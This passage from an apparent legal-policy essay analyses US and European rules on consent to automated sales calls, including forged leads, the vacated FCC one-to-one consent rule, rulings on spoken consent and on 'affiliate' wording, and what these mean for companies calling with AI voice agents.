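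Mantha's lead failed the check in the third row, and QuoteWizard could probably have found that out by asking Jornaya. A careful forger's lead could pass that check and still contain a stranger's number. Inhumanly fast typing may suggest a bot, but a consumer's own AI agent, filling in the form with permission, might type just as fast.

The website can test the last row by texting a one-time code to the number and asking the visitor to type it in. This shows that whoever filled in the form had the phone at hand, so a bot with a list of strangers' numbers would fail. But some real shoppers will abandon the form at this step. A lead generator that sells each lead for a few dollars loses that money each time, so it won't add the step unless buyers insist.

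Certificates also protect honest callers. Someone who filled in a form may forget doing so, or deny it in order to sue, and a recording of the visit is much better evidence than a line in a spreadsheet.

### Who answers for the supplier

Because the company has to prove consent, Mantha didn't have to disprove it. This greatly helps people whose consent was forged, because proving that you never visited a website is nearly impossible.

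QuoteWizard also argued that it had relied on the lead in good faith. The judge rejected this as a defense to liability, describing the TCPA as a strict-liability statute, under which a company can be liable without having intended any wrong. He added that contractual guarantees alone would hardly prove good faith. But he didn't rule out that a good-faith belief could reduce damages.

QuoteWizard sent the texts itself, but the rule is more lenient when a seller hires someone else to call. In *McCurley v. Royal Seas Cruises, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold Royal Seas automatically responsible for making sure that Prospects had consent for every call. It instead applied ordinary agency law, under which a company is responsible for someone who acts on its behalf.

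The plaintiffs first argued apparent authority, which requires that the person called reasonably believe, because of something the seller did, that the caller has the seller's permission. This failed because no evidence showed that Prospects mentioned Royal Seas before transferring a call. They also argued ratification, which means accepting what someone else did in a way that makes you responsible for it. A company can ratify unlawful calls if it knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate and takes the benefit anyway. The court found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Royal Seas had done this, given the implausible volumes and mismatched names.

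A lower court had ruled for Royal Seas, partly because Prospects had always said its calls had consent, so Royal Seas never actually knew otherwise. The blog post *Miraculous TCPA Win* (2021), also from TCPAWorld, welcomed that reasoning. The reasoning would have protected almost any seller, since a supplier that fakes consents is unlikely to admit it. The Ninth Circuit sensibly reversed the ruling, but its decision is unpublished and other courts don't have to follow it.

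The same court had ruled in favor of more distant buyers in *Flemming Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). Kristensen received an unlawful text offering a loan of up to $5,000. The company that sent it, AC Referral, worked for a marketing firm called Click Media. Manatt's *No Vicarious Liability Without Ratification, Ninth Circuit Rules* explains that the three payday lenders behind the campaign had contracts with a different firm, LeadPile, which bought and sold leads. The court held that the lenders and LeadPile couldn't have ratified AC Referral's texts, because AC Referral wasn't their agent and hadn't claimed to be. Click Media wasn't held liable either.

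These cases give a seller a reason to keep its distance from whoever collects the consent. A seller that deals with the caller directly and keeps records, as Royal Seas did, may know enough to be liable, while one that buys customers through two middlemen may not. AI agents could weaken the protection that distance gives, because a cheap agent lets a seller place calls itself instead of hiring a call center. The seller would then be in QuoteWizard's position, liable regardless of what it knew.

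A company that has to pay can try to recover the money from its supplier under the contract. That works only if a court can reach the supplier and the supplier can pay, which is doubtful for a small website operator abroad. Response Tree, for example, said it couldn't pay its own penalty.

A company that buys consent may be liable even if people really did click the form. In August 2024 the Massachusetts court let Mantha sue QuoteWizard on behalf of a class. National Law Review's *LEAD GEN MELTDOWN* reported that he accepted that many or nearly all class members might have clicked a consent form, but argued that all the forms had the same legal defect. The article put the possible damages at about $450 million. In May 2025 Mantha's lawyers asked the court to approve a settlement with a $19 million fund from QuoteWizard, about 4% of that estimate (*Mantha et al v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC*, 2025).

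PillPack, an online pharmacy, paid $6.5 million in a similar dispute. A lead generator had permission to call people and then pitched PillPack to them, but the consent form named only the lead generator, according to TCPAWorld's *LEAD LESSON* (2025). PillPack could have found this out by reading the form.

### How likely must a lawsuit be before checking pays?

A company that thinks only about money will check its leads if checking costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid. The break-even chance of having to pay is

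cost of checking ÷ (unlawful calls avoided × payment per call).

Suppose a company buys 10,000 shared leads at $4 each, 10% of them are fake, and its AI agent calls each person seven times. If the company doesn't check the leads, it makes 7,000 unlawful calls. At the statutory $500 per call, the damages are $3.5 million on leads that cost $40,000. The figures are illustrative, except for the lead price and the statutory damages.

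A check costs 50 cents a lead, or $5,000 in all, and catches 800 of the fakes, which is 80% of them. The company throws those leads away and buys replacements for $3,200, so it doesn't lose any sales. For a total of $8,200, it avoids 5,600 unlawful calls that could bring $2.8 million in damages. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to pay those damages is above 0.29%.

The $1,500 maximum for knowing violations makes checking worthwhile at an even lower chance. But most class members get much less than $500. ClaimDepot's *QuoteWizard $19M Unwanted Text Message Settlement* estimated that members would get at least $76, plus $38 for each text after the first two. The settlement fund also has to cover lawyers and administration, so the table uses a settlement cost of $60 a call.

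| Payment per unlawful call | Break-even chance if 10% of leads are fake | Break-even chance if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (settlement) | 2.4% | 16% |
| $500 | 0.29% | 1.9% |
| $1,500 | 0.10% | 0.63% |

The chance in the table is the chance of paying that amount for every unlawful call, as in a class action. A company that expects to settle has about an eighth as much financial reason to check the consent it bought as one that expects to pay $500 a call.

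The share of fakes matters as much as the damages. A buyer doesn't know that share in advance but can estimate it by checking a sample. Checking 200 leads would cost $100 and turn up about 16 fakes if 10% were fake, but only one or two if 1% were. At that price, it is hard to defend buying 10,000 leads without checking any.

To compare the table with the real risk, we need to know how often companies get sued. WebRecon, a firm that tracks consumer lawsuits, counts TCPA class actions each month, and TCPAWorld publishes the figures. *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026) reported a monthly record of 255 in April 2026, and *HEAT WAVE* (2026) put the total through May at 1,072. Monthly filings fell to 191 in June, according to *BALANCED OUT* (2026), and to 108 in July.

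| Class actions filed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | 850 | 1,072 |
| June | 202 | 191 |
| July | 198 | 108 |
| Total | 1,250 | 1,371 |

*WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026), the source of the July figures, suggested that filings may have peaked. The June post raised the possibility that disagreement among courts about text messages was responsible. That is plausible because many suits are about texts. If so, the drop is weak evidence about the risk from AI voice calls.

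At the pace of the first seven months, plaintiffs would file about 2,350 class actions in 2026. If 100,000 American companies called bought leads, each would have a 2.4% chance of being sued per year. If a million did, the chance would be 0.24%. Both denominators are guesses, and many suits end without payment, but the estimates show which parts of the table matter. With a 2.4% chance of paying, checking is clearly worthwhile at $500 a call in both columns. With a 0.24% chance, checking falls just short of breaking even at $500 a call when a tenth of the leads are fake. At settlement prices, checking is borderline even in the best case.

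These averages understate the risk to large callers. A company that calls a million people is much more likely to reach someone who will sue than one that calls a thousand, and it has to pay its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. Companies that use AI agents to call at scale therefore have more reason to check that consent is real.

### The case against the damages

Companies that defend these lawsuits say the damages far exceed the harm and attract people who look for violations to sue over. National Law Review's *MIDYEAR LITIGATION REPORT* (2025) called every TCPA class action a potential "business killer" and claimed that many defendants had gone bankrupt. Its article *NUMBERS DON'T LIE* (2025) pointed out that the TCPA doesn't make the loser pay the winner's lawyers, so lawyers have to bring class actions to earn large fees. The law firm Shipkevich PLLC's *January 2026 Litigation Update*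 (2026) called repeat plaintiffs a persistent risk for companies.

QuoteWizard made this argument about Mantha, who had answered its eighth text with "How do I get a quote?" It accused him of manufacturing a claim with help from an experienced TCPA plaintiff. The judge wasn't persuaded. Mantha may well have been gathering evidence when he replied, but he had done nothing to prompt the first eight texts.

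I think the critics are right that $500 is a crude measure of the harm from one unwanted text. A small firm that bought 500 bad leads in good faith and called each person twice would owe $500,000, which could bankrupt it. But lowering the damages for everyone would raise the break-even chance in the table, and at $60 a call many companies already have little reason to check. It would be better to cut damages only for companies that can show they checked each lead properly before calling. This would give careful companies some protection against opportunistic suits and give the others another reason to check.

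The repeat plaintiffs are also useful, because without them forged consents would go largely unpunished. Someone who receives two unlawful texts has little reason to spend months on a lawsuit. Government agencies bring few cases, while private plaintiffs now file well over a thousand class actions a year.

### Making the sale void instead

France and Spain also penalize unlawful sales calls by cancelling the sale. Under the French consumer code, a contract that follows such a call is void, as translated in French Business Law's *Article L223-1*. This rule dates from 2020, according to a summary by the French consumer institute INC, but at first it mainly protected people who had put their numbers on an opt-out list.

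Since August 11, 2026, French companies have needed consent before they make sales calls to consumers. The final text, published by the Sénat, defines consent much as the European data-protection rules do and requires the company to prove it has consent. The text left the rule on void contracts in place, so that rule now covers calls made without consent. Calls connected with an existing contract are exempt, so companies can offer related products to their own customers. Companies face fines of up to €375,000 per call, according to KTVU's *France bans cold calling*.

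Spain's rule comes from Ley 10/2025, a December 2025 law on customer service (BOE (2025) is the consolidated text). A contract made by phone is void if the call broke the rules on unsolicited calls. Consent counts only if the person expressly gave or renewed it in the two years before the call. Loans are an exception. A borrower who has already received the money must repay it with interest at the legal or agreed rate, whichever is lower.

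The French and Spanish laws differ on AI agents that only book appointments. The French rule covers contracts made as a result of an unlawful call, so it should apply when an agent books a visit and a human closes the sale at the customer's home. The Spanish rule, read literally, covers only contracts made by phone.

Voiding the sale has two advantages over damages. The customer doesn't need to find out who placed the call, because the seller's name is on the contract. And the seller loses the sale even if it didn't know the consent was fake, so it gains little by staying ignorant of how its suppliers work.

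Voiding contracts does nothing about the calls that don't lead to a sale, which are most unwanted calls. Suppose one in 500 calls to people with fake consents makes a sale worth $500, so a call earns $1 on average, and an AI agent's call costs 10 cents. If voiding a contract costs the company only that $500, calling stays profitable until more than 90% of buyers cancel. Many buyers won't know they can cancel, and some will be happy with what they bought. With American damages of $500 a call, the company would stop once its chance of having to pay them rose above 0.18% per call. A human caller who costs $1 a call would stop if even a few buyers canceled, so voiding contracts is a much weaker penalty for AI calls. It works better against companies that deliver something expensive before the customer cancels, such as an installed heat pump, since they may lose far more than their profit.

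The early French results are discouraging, though hard to interpret. People filed 16,000 reports of unwanted calls in the first month (Chekiri, *16 000 signalements en un mois*, 2026). Yaktu's *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026), an AI-assisted news digest, cited 43,000 reports for August and September, a figure from France's consumer-protection authority. Both figures count reports rather than calls, and publicity about the new law probably encouraged people to file reports. 24matins' *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026) reported in October that some people were still getting several sales calls a week or even a day, and blamed fraud, AI and the law's exceptions.

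The law may also lead companies to collect weak consents instead of giving up on calls. Before it took effect, a deputy warned in a question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, that companies could obtain consent by concealed means, such as a form or an account sign-up. The French definition of consent should invalidate many consents obtained this way, but only if someone challenges them. A customer who regrets a purchase has good reason to bring a challenge, but someone who hung up on the caller can do little more than file a report.

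## Why did a US court strike down the rule of one consent per seller?

Checking leads can catch forged consent, but it doesn't stop one real click from covering thousands of companies. To prevent such clicks, the FCC adopted a rule in December 2023 that let a person agree to automated marketing calls from only one seller at a time. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2025, before it took effect. The judges held that people can clearly agree to hear from several companies at once, and that the FCC has no power to disregard that agreement.

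### What the rule required

The rule changed the definition of prior express written consent, so it applied to automated marketing calls and texts, including calls in an AI voice. The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2024) added two requirements:

- One seller: the signed agreement could authorize "no more than one identified seller" to call or text.
- Topic: the calls had to be "logically and topically associated with the interaction that prompted the consent".

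The FCC illustrated the topic requirement with a comparison site for car loans, where a person's consent doesn't cover robocalls about loan consolidation. It declined to define "logically and topically", and expected cautious callers to stick to what consumers would clearly expect.

Comparison sites could comply in several ways. A site could list sellers with a box beside each, or link to a seller's own page, where the seller could ask for consent. It could also collect the visitor's details, pick suitable sellers and then ask for consent to calls from those sellers. Companies could still buy leads without such consent if they made contact by email or post, or by phone without an automatic dialer or an artificial voice.

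Because of that last option, the rule would have restricted AI callers more than human ones. Under this part of the TCPA, an AI agent that speaks needs written consent, but a salesperson who dials by hand does not. In the illustrative case where brokers resell a lead for 90 days, AI agents make 115 calls, 80 of them for companies that bought the lead 30 days or more after the shopper filled in the form. Few shoppers would have ticked a box for each of those companies, so nearly all 80 calls would have been unlawful. With human callers, the 20 later calls could have gone ahead if staff dialed them by hand and the number wasn't on a do-not-call list.

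Nobody measured what the rule would cost or save. The FCC put the harm from unwanted and illegal calls at $13.5 billion a year or more, but didn't estimate how much of it the rule would prevent. It also dismissed warnings about the cost to small businesses because no one had backed them with data. Commissioner Simington supported the rest of the order but dissented from the one-to-one consent requirement (*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington, Approve, Dissenting in Part*, 2023).

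### One Friday in January 2025

The FCC gave companies a year to prepare, and the rule was due to apply from January 27, 2025. The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a trade group for lead generators and insurers, had challenged the rule in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the day it was published. The group also asked the court to suspend the rule during the case. The FCC opposed the request, and the court denied it in May 2024.

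By January the change of administration had brought new leadership to the FCC. On Friday, January 24, the agency postponed the rule by up to 12 months on its own initiative. The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2025) explained that the court was probably close to a decision, and that callers acting in good faith shouldn't face lawsuits for damages in the meantime. It cited industry letters about the burden of complying. QuoteWizard's owner, LendingTree, had asked for an exception for "curated comparison shopping".

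The Eleventh Circuit vacated (cancelled) the rule later the same day, so the postponement made no practical difference. The ruling came an hour after the postponement according to the National Consumer Law Center's *11th Circuit Order Vacates One-to-One Consent Rule* (2025), and "just minutes" after it according to TCPAWorld's *Stay Granted* (2025).

### The court's argument

The Eleventh Circuit's *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025) rests on a short chain of reasoning by Judge Branch, who wrote for all three judges:

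1. The TCPA requires "prior express consent" and doesn't define it. When Congress uses a term that already has a settled meaning in the common law (the law that judges have built up case by case), courts presume that Congress meant that.
2. At common law, consent is a willingness for something to happen. It is *express* if the person states it "clearly and unmistakably", and *prior* if the person does so before the call.
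3. People can do this for several callers at once. In an earlier case, *Gorss Motels v. Safemark*, the same court had found that motel owners gave permission for advertising faxes from a hotel company's "affiliates" by signing one franchise agreement.
4. Congress let the FCC write regulations to "implement" the Act. To implement a law is to carry it out, and an agency that refuses to recognize a consent the law would accept is altering it.

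The judges concluded that the Act requires "prior express consent", and not "'prior express consent' plus".

The FCC's lawyers had made the court's decision easier. Their brief accepted that it would sometimes be reasonable to find that a consumer had willingly agreed to robocalls from several named companies. At the hearing, the FCC's lawyer considered a person who ticks boxes for three mortgage companies and a home-repair business. The lawyer agreed that the rule would void the consent to the home-repair calls, and "absolutely" agreed that without the rule, the Act would allow that consent.

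It is hard to fault the court on the topic requirement. Someone who ticks a separate box about home-repair calls has plainly agreed to them, whatever else is on the page. The requirement was also vague. The judges complained that its meaning beyond the car-loan example was "anyone's guess", and a programmer trying to build it into an AI agent would have had the same trouble.

### Did the court answer the FCC's worry?

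The one-seller requirement is harder to decide. The FCC's main argument was that people who consent to many companies with one click mostly don't know what they are agreeing to, so the law can't presume that they agreed willingly. The FCC had good examples of this. Urth Access relied on a list of 5,329 marketing partners, and the website of the insurance seller Assurance IQ linked to a partner list that included companies with no apparent connection to insurance.

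The judges replied that what the law can *presume* about consumers has no bearing on whether a particular consumer consented. They said the "particularly egregious facts" of Urth Access couldn't enlarge the FCC's powers. They also rejected the argument that the rule was good policy, calling it "perhaps a Hail Mary".

The judges are right as a matter of logic, because even if most bundled consents are not genuine, some are, and the rule would have voided those too. But their argument assumes a consumer who "clearly and unmistakably" agrees, and callers seldom know whether they have one. Suppose two people press the same button on a quote form. One has read the list of partners and wants to hear from all of them, while the other never noticed the small print. Their consent records are identical. Under the court's approach, a judge has to tell them apart after the calls, if either of them sues.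 The FCC's rule would have required both to tick a box for each company beforehand, which for five companies means four extra ticks for the first person.

Extra checkboxes matter to lead generators because many people wouldn't tick them. Those people may never have wanted the calls, or they may just have tired of the form or ticked only the names they recognized. LendingTree warned the FCC that small businesses would lose out to national brands because shoppers would choose familiar names. That harm is real, but it has more to do with competition between sellers than with what the shopper agreed to.

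The comparison with *Gorss Motels* is also weaker than the judges suggested. A motel owner who signs a franchise agreement enters a long business relationship and can ask who the affiliates are, but a visitor to ObamacarePlans.com who wants a price has no one to ask, and the companies that call may not be on the list. The opinion doesn't discuss this difference.

The FCC might have done better with a narrower rule, for example one that rejected a bundled click unless the caller could prove that the person knew who would be calling. That rule would set a standard of evidence and still allow the consents that the FCC's lawyers conceded were real. It might still have failed, given how narrowly the court read "implement".

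### Why judges now decide what consent means

The FCC would have had a stronger case twenty years ago. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept a federal agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, six months before the Eleventh Circuit heard the FCC's case. Judges may still consider an agency's view, but they must decide for themselves what the law means.

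*Loper Bright* only partly explains why the court struck down the one-to-one rule. Even under *Chevron*, an agency could not contradict a clear law, and the Eleventh Circuit thought the words were clear. But *Loper Bright* took away what was probably the FCC's best reply. *Chevron* let an agency adopt its own reading of an ambiguous law even where a court had already read it another way. The FCC could have argued that a phrase Congress left undefined is ambiguous, and that *Gorss Motels* therefore didn't settle its meaning. After June 2024 the FCC could no longer make that argument, and the Eleventh Circuit could rely on its own earlier cases.

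Under *Loper Bright*, courts must still respect discretion that Congress has given an agency, within the limits of that discretion. The FCC relied on its power to "implement" the TCPA, but the judges didn't think that power covered the one-consent-per-seller rule.

The second Supreme Court decision, *McLaughlin*, concerns private lawsuits. A federal law, the Hobbs Act, sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts. Seven of those courts had therefore held that trial judges must follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*), though trial judges must still give the agency's reading "appropriate respect". Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that companies that don't use their chance to challenge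 an order early shouldn't be able to contest its validity when someone sues them (quoted in Telecompetitor, *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*).

So even if the one-to-one rule had survived the January 2025 ruling, any company sued under it could have asked the trial judge to disregard it from June onward. Some judges would probably have agreed, leaving callers with different rules in different courts.

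*McLaughlin* can also hurt callers. The Eleventh Circuit's cancellation of the rule applies nationwide because the case came directly from the FCC, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eleventh Circuit Re-Opens TCPA Lead Generator Loophole* (2025). But the court's reading of "prior express consent" binds only federal trial judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. A judge in Massachusetts could decide, without the FCC, that nobody who clicked on a list as long as Urth Access's had expressly consented to calls from the companies on it. Callers also can't count on the FCC's more lenient interpretations, such as its view that giving out a phone number invites calls to it.

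The same approach has also defeated another FCC rule. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the requirement that consent to marketing calls be in writing, according to JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*.

### Reactions, and an attempt to revive the rule

Lead sellers were delighted. TCPAWorld's post about the postponement opened with "Sometimes when you help save the world you just have to pose." The Ecommerce Innovation Alliance's *State Attorneys General Push Back Against Landmark Ruling* called the decision a significant win for businesses that obtain consent lawfully.

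Consumer groups thought the court had removed a simple protection. Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center said that telemarketers made over 1.4 billion calls a month, and that reducing that number would have made it easier for phone companies to spot and block scam calls. Her organization has claimed that the rule would have eliminated "billions" of unwanted robocalls each month. That is hard to reconcile with her figure, since the rule covered only marketing calls and wouldn't have stopped all of them.

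Small businesses were on both sides of the rule. Some buy leads, but hundreds of owners had written to the FCC in support of it because marketing calls tied up their phone lines. One owner, who worked in real estate, had to answer every call in case it was a customer.

The government didn't appeal, so on February 19, 2025, the consumer group National Consumers League and four individuals asked to join the case to defend the rule. In March they asked the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 28 attorneys general supported them, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). The FCC and the Justice Department opposed the request to join. The FCC's *Respondents' Opposition to Proposed Intervenors' Motion to Intervene* (2025) argued that the government should be free to decide when to stop defending its own rule.

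The Eleventh Circuit turned the newcomers away on April 22 because they were about a year late. Requests to join such a case are due within 30 days of its start, which here meant by late February 2024. The FCC was still defending the rule then, so the consumer groups had little reason to think they would have to. As a result, the full court never considered whether the three judges had been right. Consumer groups that care about an agency's rule would be wise to join the case at the outset, in case the agency stops defending it.

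The cancellation became final on April 30, 2025. In August the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) put the earlier definition back into the rules, describing this as a purely ministerial step. That definition doesn't limit the number of sellers or the topic. But it refers to "the seller", so a plaintiff can still argue that a form has to identify the company that calls, as in the dispute over PillPack's calls.

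The court sent the matter back to the FCC, so the agency could try again, but that looks unlikely for now. In October 2025 its commissioners voted unanimously to propose loosening or dropping several other TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

### Who can still require one-to-one consent

The Eleventh Circuit decided only what the FCC may demand under the TCPA. It didn't approve any bundled consent, and a company that relies on one still has to prove that the person clearly and unmistakably agreed to its calls. The ruling also left the do-not-call rules in place. The judges didn't decide several other objections, including whether the one-to-one rule violated the First Amendment, so a future version of the rule could face them.

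Congress could write one-to-one consent into the TCPA, and states can put it in their own telemarketing laws. Phone carriers can require it from companies that use their networks. Some federal rules outside the TCPA, including the FTC's rule on prerecorded sales calls, already have similar requirements.

A seller doesn't need to wait for any of them. It can instruct its AI agent to call only if the consent record names the seller, which software can easily check. Without that instruction, the agent has to guess how a judge would read the web page, including whether the small print was visible and whether "marketing partners" covered the caller. By giving the instruction, the seller would give up most of the cheap resold leads, including the 40-cent ones that are nearly a year old.

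## How far can a consent be stretched?

The scope of a consent is the set of callers, subjects, channels and technologies it covers. A consent record that names the seller may still leave out what the seller may call about, who may place the calls and whether a machine may speak. Companies stretch a consent by filling these gaps in their own favor. Courts have interpreted consent broadly when companies called their own customers, even about something the customer didn't have in mind. Strangers have had less success relying on consent given to someone else. The FCC asked in 2024 how its rules should treat consent to AI-generated calls but has not adopted an answer.

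### A phone number on a pest-control contract

Radley Bradford hired Sovereign Pest Control, a Texas company, to treat his home, and gave his cellphone number on the service agreement. He later said he gave it in case the company "needed to get in contact" with him. During the agreement, the company called him with prerecorded messages asking him to schedule a "renewal inspection". He booked inspections and renewed the plan four times. Then he brought a proposed class action, arguing that the calls were marketing and that he had never given the written consent the FCC requires for marketing.

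The Fifth Circuit ruled for the company in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated* on February 25, 2026. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for three judges that Bradford had consented to the calls. He had apparently expected appointment reminders, but he "did not so limit the calls" when he gave his number, and he never objected to them. The court also took his four renewals as support for the conclusion that his consent covered calls of this kind.

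The result seems fair to this customer, who kept acting on the calls, but the reasoning is harder to accept. The court defined express consent as consent "requiring no inference or implication to supply its meaning", yet nothing it quoted from Bradford mentioned recorded messages or renewals. The judges inferred his agreement to those from what he left unsaid and what he did later. The TCPA also requires consent *before* the call. A renewal may show that he welcomed the next year's calls, but not that he had agreed to the first one.

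Under the ruling, a company also gets wider consent if it asks for a number without saying why. If Sovereign Pest had written "we will call this number with appointment reminders" on its form, Bradford would have had a good argument that renewal calls went too far. Customers can set a limit, but few think to do so when they give a pest-control firm their phone number.

Later plaintiffs may do better with an argument that Bradford raised too late. In his reply brief, he contended that giving a number is implied, not express, consent, and that the FCC was wrong to treat it as enough in 1992. The court held that he had forfeited the argument, and added that it would fail anyway because his consent was express. He had also confirmed in later conversations that the company could call his cellphone. Someone who only typed a number into a web form and raised the argument in time would have a stronger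 case.

### Spoken consent to sales calls

*Bradford* also changed the form that consent can take. The court reasoned as follows:

1. After *McLaughlin*, judges read the TCPA for themselves, without deferring to the FCC.
2. The Act requires "prior express consent" and doesn't mention writing.
3. The 1990 edition of Black's Law Dictionary, a standard American legal reference published the year before the Act, defined express consent as "directly given, either viva voce or in writing". *Viva voce* means by word of mouth.
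4. Congress therefore allowed spoken consent for every automated call, and the FCC had no basis for demanding a written one when the call is marketing.

This let the judges avoid deciding whether the renewal calls were marketing. The argument is convincing about the word "express", since it is hard to see how a clear spoken "yes" could be anything else. It is weaker on the FCC's powers. Elrod mentioned that Congress told the agency to write regulations to "implement" the Act, but didn't consider whether requiring a signature might do that, for instance by making consent easier to prove. The Eleventh Circuit had read "implement" narrowly a year earlier, when it struck down the one-to-one rule.

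A trial court soon applied the two rulings together. Deborah Bradley signed up for a dental savings plan in 2018 and allegedly agreed aloud to prerecorded calls, according to Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright to Hold Written Consent* (2026). When the plan expired, the company kept calling her with recorded messages urging her to renew. She sued on behalf of a class of former customers.

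In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland certified her class and held that the FCC's disclosures had to be in writing, so even a recorded "yes" on the phone was not enough, as MS Law Group's *Circuit Court Denies Appeal on Verbal Consent Under the TCPA* explained. The appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, declined to step in early. After the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin*, the company asked the trial judge to reconsider. On March 20, in *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com* (2026), Judge Brandan Hurson ruled that her spoken consent was enough and decertified the class. Squire Patton Boggs' *Strike Two for TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* described how the opinion drew on both appeals courts.

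Bradley had also argued that she agreed only to informational messages. The judge replied, according to Mondaq's *TCPA Decision Weakens FCC Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing*, that the distinction between informational and marketing calls came from the FCC and not from Congress. That settles what form of consent the law requires, but not what she agreed to. A customer who tells a company "You can send me recorded reminders about my plan" has given prior, express, spoken consent to reminders, but hasn't given permission to sell her anything. Bradley's case also supported a generous reading less strongly than Bradford's, because her plan had ended and she had no string of renewals to suggest that she welcomed the calls.

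Whether people can sue as a class may matter more to callers than the point about form. When everyone ticks the same box, one ruling on the wording can decide thousands of claims, as in Mantha's class action against QuoteWizard. When people consent aloud, a court may have to find out what each of them said. In the earlier fake-leads example, a class could claim $3.5 million, while one person suing alone could claim $3,500.

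### Where a spoken "yes" is enough

*Bradford* binds federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* pointed out that the judges were deciding a private lawsuit and did not strike down the FCC's regulation. The written standard therefore still applies where courts haven't rejected it. The lawyers Dori and Moss thought the Supreme Court might take up the question if the appeals courts come to disagree, but said it was too soon to tell. An appeal by Bradley would put the question before the Fourth Circuit.

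Some courts have taken a different approach from the Fifth Circuit. Days after the ruling, Bond and Ricci (2026), in *TCPA Reset*, warned companies that other circuits either follow the FCC's written standard or apply their own interpretation of express consent, and that state telemarketing laws may require written consent even if the TCPA does not. Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026) gave the same advice about state laws after the Maryland decision. The FTC's separate rule on prerecorded sales calls also remains in force after *Bradford*.

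State law matters in the lawsuit over AI calls seeking mass-tort clients. *Bradford* controls the federal claim, but the complaint, which Law360 covered, also relies on Texas law. If the firms prove spoken consent, they may defeat a TCPA argument that it had to be in writing but still have to answer the state claim. *Bradford* doesn't help them if they can't prove any consent.

The FCC still distinguishes marketing calls from informational ones. The new opt-out rules it released in October 2026 treat the two differently, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. A company that calls nationwide therefore has to keep sorting its calls into the two categories, even if a Texas judge would ignore the difference when deciding what form the consent had to take.

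Spoken consent suits AI agents well. *Bradford* concerned prerecorded calls, but the TCPA covers "artificial or prerecorded" voices in a single phrase, so the same reasoning should apply to an AI voice. When a customer calls, an agent can end by asking whether the company may phone about other offers, and under *Bradford* a clear "yes" could authorize later sales calls. That customer may well know more about what is coming than a visitor who pressed "continue" above Fluent's gray print. But the company no longer has to explain that the calls will be automated, or that the customer can buy without agreeing to them, because those disclosures are part of the written standard.

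Spoken consent is also becoming harder to prove. Bond and Ricci advise companies to document it carefully and make it independently verifiable. A caller's own recording used to be good evidence, but a dishonest caller could now use software to clone a person's voice from samples and fake a recording of them saying "yes", which the person would have trouble disproving.

### Who counts as an affiliate?

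In *Satterfield*, a case from 2009, the customer had agreed in writing to receive promotions, and the argument was over whose.

Laci Satterfield registered with the website Nextones to get her young son a free ringtone. She ticked a box that read "Yes! I would like to receive promotions from Nextones affiliates and brands." According to the form, she might not get the free content if she declined. At 12:30 a.m. on January 18, 2006, she received a text advertising *Cell*, a Stephen King novel published by Simon & Schuster.

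Simon & Schuster had hired a marketing company, ipsh!, which got her number in a list of 100,000 cellphone numbers from the firm that licensed them for Nextones. Another company, mBlox, sent the texts until complaints arrived, then refused to send any more. The publisher's only connection to Nextones was the phone numbers and an abbreviation at the end of the message, "PwdByNexton".

The trial court thought this was enough, and the Ninth Circuit reversed it. Judge Smith (2009), in *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster, Inc*, began from a dictionary definition of express consent as consent "clearly and unmistakably stated", the phrase that the Eleventh Circuit later relied on. He then read the two words in the tick box in their ordinary sense:

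- An *affiliate* is a company related to another by ownership or control. Nextones neither owned nor controlled Simon & Schuster, and the record showed no direct contract between them.
- A *brand* is a class of goods identified as one firm's product. The promotion came from Simon & Schuster, and adding "PwdByNexton" didn't change that, or any advertiser could become a Nextones brand by adding the same letters.

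Nextones' own website used "affiliates" more loosely, for companies that sold things like ringtones and graphics. A book publisher didn't fit that description either.

Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Executes Dictionary Attack on Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2009) described consequences for any marketer that outsourced its messages and relied on similar wording. The consent ruling is also more secure today than the rest of the opinion, because the court interpreted "affiliates" without relying on the FCC. Its holding that a text is a "call" rested on deference to the agency, which is no longer a safe basis.

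A lead generator can avoid *Satterfield* by writing "marketing partners" instead of "affiliates" in its consent form. "Affiliate" has a defined meaning in company law, while "marketing partner" can mean anyone who buys the list. Later decisions on such wording seem to favor the caller when the person could have worked out who would be calling. The motel owners in *Gorss Motels* could have done so, but the people Urth Access called could not. Neither decision sets a maximum number of companies that one consent can cover.

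A contractor that calls on the seller's behalf is different from an unrelated company. Sovereign Pest hired Southern Pest Control to call Bradford, and nobody disputed that these calls counted as Sovereign Pest's own. On that view, a seller that hires an AI vendor to call its customers shouldn't need a consent naming the vendor. The vendor can't use the same consent to call for its other clients. That limit is worth writing into the contract, because the vendor will have all its clients' numbers in one system.

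### Does "prerecorded" include a conversation?

An AI agent that composes its sentences as it talks is not playing a recording, so whether an older consent covers it depends first on the words the person saw.

| Wording of the consent | Does it mention a talking AI agent? |
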